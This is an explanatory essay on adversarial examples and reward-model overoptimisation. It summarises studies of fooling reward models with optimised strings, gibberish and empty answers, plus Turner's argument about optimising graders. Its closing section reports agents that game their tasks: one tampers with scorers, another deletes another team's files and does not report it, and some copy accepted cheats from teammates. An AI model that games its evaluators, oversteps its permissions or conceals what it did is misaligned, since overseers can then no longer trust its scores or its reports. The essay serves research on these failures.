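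Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make deep networks behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. Their "fast gradient sign method" calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. They tested it on handwritten digits, which people can still easily read after the changes. The error rate of a logistic model that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits barely helped, and an ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of digits altered to fool all twelve.

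The linear account also explains why an image that fools one model often fools another, since models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They found that one type of model was more resistant, the radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to particular examples. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. Such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions proved very hard to train.

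*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks compute a function made of linear pieces joined at creases, so if the explanation were exactly true, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. The linear account is therefore at best an approximation for deep networks. Many small, coordinated changes can still add up to a large error, because this only requires the error to keep growing along the path.

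### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks give weight to such faint patterns because the patterns help to predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change an attacker can make, and non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

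Optimising for accuracy can select a classifier that is easy to fool. In a simple example, objects of two classes differ in two measurements. The coarse one averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed and independent within each class, the most accurate classifier gives the faint measurement 40 times as much weight as the coarse one and is right 98.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 reduces this to about 8 per cent. The same attack reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the coarse measurement from 84 per cent to 79.

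To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They altered each image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a bird might be labelled "bicycle". They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all the images from each original class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. Accuracy in this version was still 43.7 per cent.

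In another experiment, they used a network already trained to resist attacks to filter the images, keeping only the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on the filtered images produced much more robust classifiers. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, and a different network trained on the same data will probably share it.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs can have other causes, and mention a researcher who constructed some that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, since the experiments extracted them from networks trained in one particular way, on labelled data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 review of this research, describes a network that failed to learn the exact rule for telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding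 sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million random tests. Yet the boundary it had learned cut through the spheres in most directions, so there were still points it would misclassify.

### How much of the space a network claims

The most recent explanation concerns how many inputs a network accepts as members of a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence was high enough. They then estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its members vary.

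A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. Natural photographs of any one class vary in about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with the number of ways its members can vary, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people would, and most of them look like noise. CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, matched a description to images that varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible ways. The figure was about the same when the description was a meaningless string of letters.

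If the "cat" set fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog lies very close to it. If this is right, networks with smaller sets should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, none of them trained to have smaller sets. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had dimensions of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images on the same measure. In a few of these networks' smallest classes, images generated from noise began to look like recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

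The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Natural photographs stand in for everything people would accept as a cat, which also includes drawings and grainy pictures. The sampling method itself also produces part of the link between dimension and distance. When a tiny change to noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the resulting samples keep nearly all of the noise's variety, which makes the set look high-dimensional. The correlation with robustness fits the theory but doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

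These explanations are compatible. Small changes can add up in any high-dimensional input, training gives weight to patterns that people ignore, and the training examples constrain the network in only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. All three should apply equally to a network that outputs a reward instead of the name of an animal.

### The same search without an attacker

Someone attacking an image classifier looks for the small change δ that makes the network's error at x + δ as large as possible. A system that optimises a learned score V looks for the x that makes V(x) as large as possible. Both can adjust the input in the same way to increase the quantity they are maximising. The optimiser is looking for a high score, not a mistake, so it may find excellent options if there are enough of them. But it doesn't have to stay close to an ordinary input. For this reason, *Ironing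 Out the Squiggles* warns that a function that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs is not safe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

The danger depends on how the evaluator connects to the system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when researchers use the helper to inspect the main system's inner workings.

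### Three levels of pressure on evaluators of mathematics

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how well evaluators withstand increasing adversarial pressure. They studied three process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution rather than only the final answer. Two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the score of the last step is used as the solution's score. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, is designed to identify the first mistake, so the solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

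Tiwari and colleagues began with edits that involved no search. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, as it should with a good evaluator. Edits that damaged the reasoning had more erratic effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork. They describe Skywork as better at noticing that a solution belongs to a different question, but their averages show a smaller drop for Skywork (0.20) than for Qwen (0.32).

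Next they used the evaluators' gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then added the same strings to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used.

| Evaluator | 2024 problems, no string | 2024 problems, 100 tokens | 2025 problems, no string | 2025 problems, 100 tokens |
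|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The strings that fooled the smaller Skywork model consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". They worked almost as well on the new problems, so they exploited a general weakness rather than a quirk of eight solutions. The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool, and the search failed to fool Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's scoring rule protected it, because only the lowest step score counts and a string that raises one step's score may lower another's. But Qwen scored the solutions lower with the search's strings than with no string, so the failure may be due as much to a weak search as to a strong evaluator.

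In the last test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model on the 2024 problems, with an evaluator's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model as evaluator, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen as evaluator, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent, combines these two runs.

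When Qwen was the evaluator, the trained model answered every problem with the same sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematics, so it contains no mathematical mistakes. Qwen had resisted the token search but failed completely in training, because the search only added strings to existing solutions, while training could also remove the solution. A designer who relied on the token search would have chosen the wrong evaluator.

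To find out what the Skywork-trained model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the model before training, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but it can reflect little improvement in the mathematics, because accuracy stayed close to zero. The drop was also far larger than in the first test, where rewording lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. The first test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would fit with training having moved the solutions towards the kind of text where style affects the evaluator's scores most.

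The language model in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The results therefore support the weak claim, that a high score stops indicating high quality, more clearly than the strong claim, that optimisation made the outcome worse. A more capable model could also have earned some of its reward by actually solving problems.

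### Gibberish that beats good answers

The solutions that Skywork overrated at least looked like mathematics. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would also overrate obviously meaningless text. They trained a language model to write answers, but replaced each token with a different one according to a fixed random scheme before passing the text to the reward model. The language model received only the resulting score, and by adjusting its writing to raise it, gradually learned which nonsense strings the reward model scored highly.

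The main target was a Skywork reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 an average score of 17.48. The scrambled text averaged −18.15 before training and 43.78 after, when all 800 samples beat GPT-5's answer to the same question. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the system produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The reward model scored this 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. In a similar attack on a Qwen reward model, 93 per cent of samples scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

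Random strings of tokens, by contrast, averaged −3.42 on the Skywork reward model, and none beat GPT-5, so the model handled typical nonsense correctly. In a variant of the attack that averaged 33.64, Zhang and colleagues found that the first 1,792 tokens of the strings scored only about 7, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. A reviewer who tested the evaluator only on random strings, or on shortened versions of the successful ones, would have missed the failures that the search found.

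The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a highly ranked reward model had extreme errors and that ordinary reinforcement learning can find them from scores alone. It doesn't mean that normal training will produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and the scrambling made it easy to reach strings that a language model would otherwise almost never write, like the high-reward string that Kwa and colleagues found.

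### Is this just ordinary error?

Some researchers think adversarial inputs are overrated as a guide to Goodhart's law. They point out that any model that isn't perfectly accurate is wrong somewhere, and anyone with a better model can find out where. Suppose one model is right 99 per cent of the time, another is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If you search for inputs on which they disagree, the weaker model will be wrong in about 10 cases out of 11. By this reasoning, eliminating adversarial inputs would require perfect accuracy on everything, which these researchers don't consider a sensible research goal. They add that nothing in an ordinary optimisation problem deliberately picks the input on which the evaluator does worst.

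They are right that an optimiser looks for high scores, not for errors as such. A large set of options can even make its task easier, since it may include some that people have already tried and liked. But in the gibberish study, random strings practically never fooled the reward model, while optimised strings always fooled the same model. The error rate is therefore not enough to judge an evaluator. We also need to know whether a search can find the errors and whether they score higher than the good options.

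The disagreement is partly about the word "adversarial". If it covers every mistake that someone can find on purpose, then adversarial inputs are ordinary errors. In image research it usually means a more surprising mistake, on an input very similar to one the model handles correctly. The empty answer that Qwen accepted is adversarial only in the broad sense, but an optimiser can exploit both kinds of mistake.

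### Turner's case against optimising a grader

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that if every learned evaluator has such errors, nobody should build an agent whose aim is to satisfy one. Turner was criticising a design in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them, and the actor aims only for the highest rating. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If some strange plan would make the grader wrongly predict an enormous number, the actor would choose it over a plan that would produce more diamonds but get a lower rating.

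Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices things that sway his mother's judgement but shouldn't. He ends up looking for whatever would make her approve, whether or not it involves work. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks, because fooling his mother would not get any work done.

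The argument relies on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. Among so many, some will almost certainly fool any grader, including a panel of thoughtful people, and a capable enough actor will find them. Turner thinks that a simpler goal wouldn't help much, since a grader for planting flowers could be fooled too, and that a cleverer grader wouldn't help much either if the actor became cleverer at the same time. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner's later essay, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". The alternative is an agent that directly values diamonds, or whatever else the designers want. Turner's claim is about what a finished agent is trying to do, and leaves open whether developers should use graders to train it.

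Critics reply that the same problem returns when developers try to give an agent the right values. An agent mistakenly rewarded for producing pictures of diamonds may come to value pictures, and will then pursue them with all its ability. Turner answers that values needn't be perfect. People love their families imperfectly and inconsistently, yet they rarely search for ways to exploit those imperfections. The critics accept this for small flaws, but not for an agent that values the wrong thing. They also argue that a grader needn't be perfect, only good enough that the actor it grades can't fool it.

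People also disagree about whether any capable agent could avoid optimising a grader. Some critics argue that people choose plans by imagining them and seeing how good they seem. Turner replies that people consider a few plausible plans and do not search all possible ones for whatever would impress them most. Using a generator of plausible plans does make a difference. Sampling a long essay in praise of a company from a language model usually gives a readable essay, while searching for the text that scores highest as praise may give the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. But the critics point out that the safety of a short list of plans depends on the process that produced it.

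The experiments on reward models support Turner's premise that strong searches find plans that fool a grader. They also support the critics, because the failure occurred in training, which Turner's proposal does not rule out. Training reinforced an empty sentence in the model trained against Qwen because the evaluator rated it highly. This could happen without the model wanting a high score, and an agent's values could go wrong in the same way.

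### Whether evaluators can become robust enough

Much of this dispute depends on whether better training can remove the errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained in the usual way would keep "weird squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find. He also predicted that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly requires a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. With enough of both, he expected that training on adversarial inputs would probably work.

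The review cautiously favours Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes to images, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. These changes also altered what people reported seeing, although they were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two images. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Training had apparently given the networks some of the same weaknesses as people.

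Despite more than a decade of research on the problem, one of the more robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied resisted attack on only 71 per cent of test images, and even the most robust still accepted far larger sets of images than natural photographs would fill. Evaluating plans is also harder than recognising animals. Developers who train a classifier to resist attacks can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so they can produce unlimited correctly labelled examples. No such rule holds for unfamiliar plans, because changing one detail may turn a good outcome into a terrible one. People would have to supply the labels, and they can be fooled too.

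## How training moves a system away from the data its evaluator learned from

An evaluator usually learns from examples produced by a system that has not yet been optimised against it. Optimisation then changes the system, and by the end of training the evaluator is scoring behaviour that its data hardly covered. An evaluator that passed every check at the start can therefore still give misleading scores later. This is a policy-induced shift, which can occur without an attacker or outside event.

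### The loop step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers build the evaluator for a language model. They first train the language model to imitate good answers written by people, then fit a reward model r to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. They assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If r scores A 2 points above B, for example, people should prefer A 88 per cent of the time.

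In one of their examples, a rater compared two models' answers to the question of who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious. A reward model cannot learn from this comparison alone which of these differences mattered. It needs other comparisons that separate them, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one.

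Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate this shift. If longer answers in the training data were always better, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict people's choices well. When developers optimise a language model against it, the answers grow until they are longer than almost anything the raters saw. At that length people would prefer something shorter, but the reward model still raises the score for every added paragraph. Training therefore reinforces the extra length, which takes the next batch of answers even further from the data. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

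*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in general terms. Strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. Training does not correct this unless developers ask people to judge the new outputs.

### Low average error can hide a large loss

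Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data, so the test measures its average error on outputs like those in that data. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except about one kind of answer, which it overrates by 20 points and which makes up one in 10,000 answers in the data. Its average error is 0.002. If the model being trained against it learns to give that kind of answer half the time, the average error rises to 10, although the reward model hasn't changed.

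When there are few options and the data cover all of them, a low average error limits regret, which is the true value a system loses by choosing the highest-scoring option instead of the best one. Let ε be the evaluator's average absolute error on the data, and let m be the share of the data that belongs to the rarest option. Regret for a single choice is then at most ε/m. If the system picks k when b is the best option, k must score at least as high as b, so the absolute errors on the two options add up to at least the difference in their true values. An error of size e on any option adds at least m × e to the average, so the two errors can't add up to more than ε/m.

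With 100 equally common options and an average error of 0.01, the system loses at most 1. If the rarest option makes up a billionth of the data, the same guarantee requires an average error of a billionth. Language models choose among far more possible answers than any dataset contains, so most never appear in the data and the guarantee disappears. For any average error above zero, there is some distribution of data under which the highest-scoring option is terrible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the practical version of this point about AI judges. A judge can agree better with people on ordinary examples and still make a kind of mistake that is too rare to affect that measurement but common in an optimiser's output.

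### Values for actions that nobody tried

The clearest demonstration of this problem is in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try any of its own. This is useful when mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) found in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that standard algorithms fail badly in this setting.

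These algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. Each entry in the record contains a situation, the action taken, the reward r and the next situation s′. The algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where γ is a discount slightly below 1 and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in s′. If the record has no example of a′ being taken in s′, the network can only extrapolate its value from other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

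Extrapolation can err in either direction, but taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, which is the optimiser's curse again. Here the error also compounds, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for the situation before it. If every situation offers ten equally good actions and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. With this error at every step and γ = 0.99, the overestimate can build up to about 152.

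When an agent that acts for itself overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that such overestimates may even help, by leading the agent to explore what it doesn't know. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets this correction.

They tested the idea on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data for a million steps, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of an expert's behaviour. It soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it overrated, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task. Training on a large and deliberately varied dataset didn't solve the problem either. In *Benchmarking Batch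 Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

Unlike in offline reinforcement learning, a language model trained with a reward model generates new answers throughout training. But a fixed reward model isn't updated with human judgements of those answers, so an overrated answer goes uncorrected, just as an overrated action does offline.

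### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied how far this goes in language models. They needed the true value of a very large number of answers, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

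They measured how far the optimised model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from its starting level, followed two simple formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α represents the gain from optimising and β a loss that grows with distance, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak when choosing among about 150 answers and disappear at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

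Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

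These curves support the strong claim, since the gold score falls. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy couldn't cause that fall, for the reasons given in the section on tails. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is answers outside the proxy's training data, and their formula gives a rough idea of how much fresh data might help. If developers retrain the proxy on new answers at regular intervals, so that each of k stages covers a distance of d/k, then each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they add d(α − β log d + β log k). The improvement over a single stage is βd log k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

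The biggest weakness of the study is the gold model, which belongs to the same family as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. If it does, the experiment would miss errors that people would notice. Another limitation is that the language models were versions of GPT-3, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. They expected their formulas might not hold for models that can.

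*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in techniques that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The problem presumably persists without a reward model because the comparisons still cover only some of the answers that the trained model can produce.

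In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the reward model up to date as the language model changed. They fed it the language model's internal activations and updated a small part of it at every training step. Compared with the same training without these changes, this raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability, and by 6.3 per cent on a summarising task. These gains fit the idea that a fixed reward model becomes outdated. However, the updates used no new human labels. They trained the reward model on pairs of the answers it already scored highest and lowest, so the method has no obvious way to correct the reward model when it scores a bad answer highest.

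### When the evaluator is wrong close to home

Staying near its starting point does not guarantee that a system is safe, because a policy that moves less can be overrated more. Wahi gives a small example in which three answers are equally likely and all worth 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. One policy moves to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, and its average proxy score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013 nats, but its average proxy score rises to 0.40. Since every answer is worth 0, both scores are entirely error.

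Wahi's larger example has five possible answers, with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Two proxies score these answers. The first is roughly right about the three most common answers but gives the two rarest the highest scores, 0.92 and 1. The second is right or nearly right about every answer except the most common one, which it scores 0.9 although its true value is 0. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling, calculated from these numbers.

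| Answers drawn (n) | Score, rare answers overrated | True value | Score, common answer overrated | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the true value when the evaluator's error is on rare answers, though stronger selection then ruins it. If the error is on the common answer, choosing the better of two answers already lowers the true value, and choosing the best of eight removes nearly all of it. Yet the best-of-eight policy moves further when the error is on rare answers, by 1.1 nats compared with 0.67.

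Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true value may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover as optimisation of the proxy increases. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

Wahi also reports a practical case in which an automatic search for better prompts raised the share of a system's explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The winning prompt simply used the vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

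Limiting the distance still helps somewhat. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving by a KL divergence of D can increase the average error by at most M√(D/2). With scores and true values between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a limit of 0.02 nats keeps the increase to at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the bound is 1, the full width of the scale. The limit does not reduce any error that was present at the start.

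Errors on answers similar to the evaluator's training data should at least be easier to find. In the table, the second evaluator gives ordinary answers an average score of 0.75 when they are worth 0.31, so anyone who checked a few dozen by hand would probably notice. Such a check could miss an error that affects one ordinary answer in a million until optimisation made it common. Distance from the training data therefore matters partly because it determines which errors developers are likely to have caught before optimisation.

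### Shift and specification gaming

Gao and colleagues regard the overoptimisation of a reward model as a special case of specification gaming. The two overlap, but a learned evaluator can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to predict the labels people would give, or those labels may not match what people want. A shift in the data makes the first error worse, while the second can occur even if the evaluator predicts every label perfectly. The robotic hand they mention, which learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, is an example of the second. Their own experiment could not detect such errors, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

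The boat race game computed its score from a rule its programmers had written, not from labels, so recording more laps and their scores would not have fixed the fault. By contrast, new human comparisons of long answers would correct a reward model that overrates them. One way to distinguish the two problems is to ask whether new labels from the same source, collected on the new behaviour, would lower that behaviour's score. If they would, training has moved the system beyond the data its evaluator learned from, and if not, the specification itself is wrong.

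Even a hand-written score can depend on a kind of shift. In the boat race, the designers' experience of ordinary racing served the same role as a reward model's training data. In both cases the error was there from the start, and optimisation turned a behaviour nobody had examined into the usual one.

### Sudden falls as agents become more capable

In Gao and colleagues' curves, the true objective declines smoothly, so a developer who could measure it occasionally would have early warning. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found more abrupt changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained reinforcement learning agents on faulty rewards in several simulated environments, including road traffic and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing the network size, the number of training steps, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise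 in their observations.

Larger networks tended to earn more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. Giving agents finer control over their actions left the faulty reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In some environments the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability, usually because the agents had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions.

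A toy example shows why the score doesn't reveal when an agent starts exploiting a loophole. Suppose an agent of capability c can do the task honestly, for a score and true value of 5 + c, or exploit a loophole, for a score of 3c and a true value of zero. It picks whichever scores higher. At c = 2.4, the honest method scores 7.4 and the loophole 7.2, so the agent does the task. At c = 2.6, the honest method scores 7.6 and the loophole 7.8, so it exploits the loophole. The agent's score has risen steadily from 7.4 to 7.8, while the true value has fallen from 7.4 to zero. Tests on agents with c below 2.5 would not have revealed the problem, because their scores equalled the true value of their work.

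Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount, and that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance. The findings are compatible, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and either model can write a more verbose answer. A larger network makes a difference when the exploit takes skill that a smaller one lacks. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that larger networks aren't always more capable, so they tried other measures of capability.

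### What current cheating rates can show

Data on specification gaming by commercial models have become much better. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results from a test in which agents have an opportunity to cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures and some details of the method.

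| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate may not differ from those of its neighbours in the table. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far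 too large to be due to chance.

The test behind the table wasn't designed to show how hard each company optimised its models. Measuring the effect of optimisation pressure would require testing the same model on the same tasks, with the same flawed reward, at several stages of training, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. These 20 models differ in size, training data, rewards and how hard their developers worked to discourage cheating. Some of the strongest models cheat least, so a highly capable agent need not cheat often, at least in scenarios like these. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' results, because they kept the faulty reward fixed while the agents improved, whereas companies can correct their rewards between one model and the next.

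How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of successful results involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more. The models' training was the same throughout, so none of this difference reflects optimisation pressure during training.

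Measured rates of cheating are also uncertain. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to check each agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. They treat the resulting rates as lower limits because this monitor can miss cases.

The behaviour of other agents may matter most. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94 per cent when they saw that the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those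 that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This policy-induced shift requires no further training, because each agent's output becomes part of what its neighbours see. Testing agents alone can therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

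## Why optimal decisions and designs leave little margin for change

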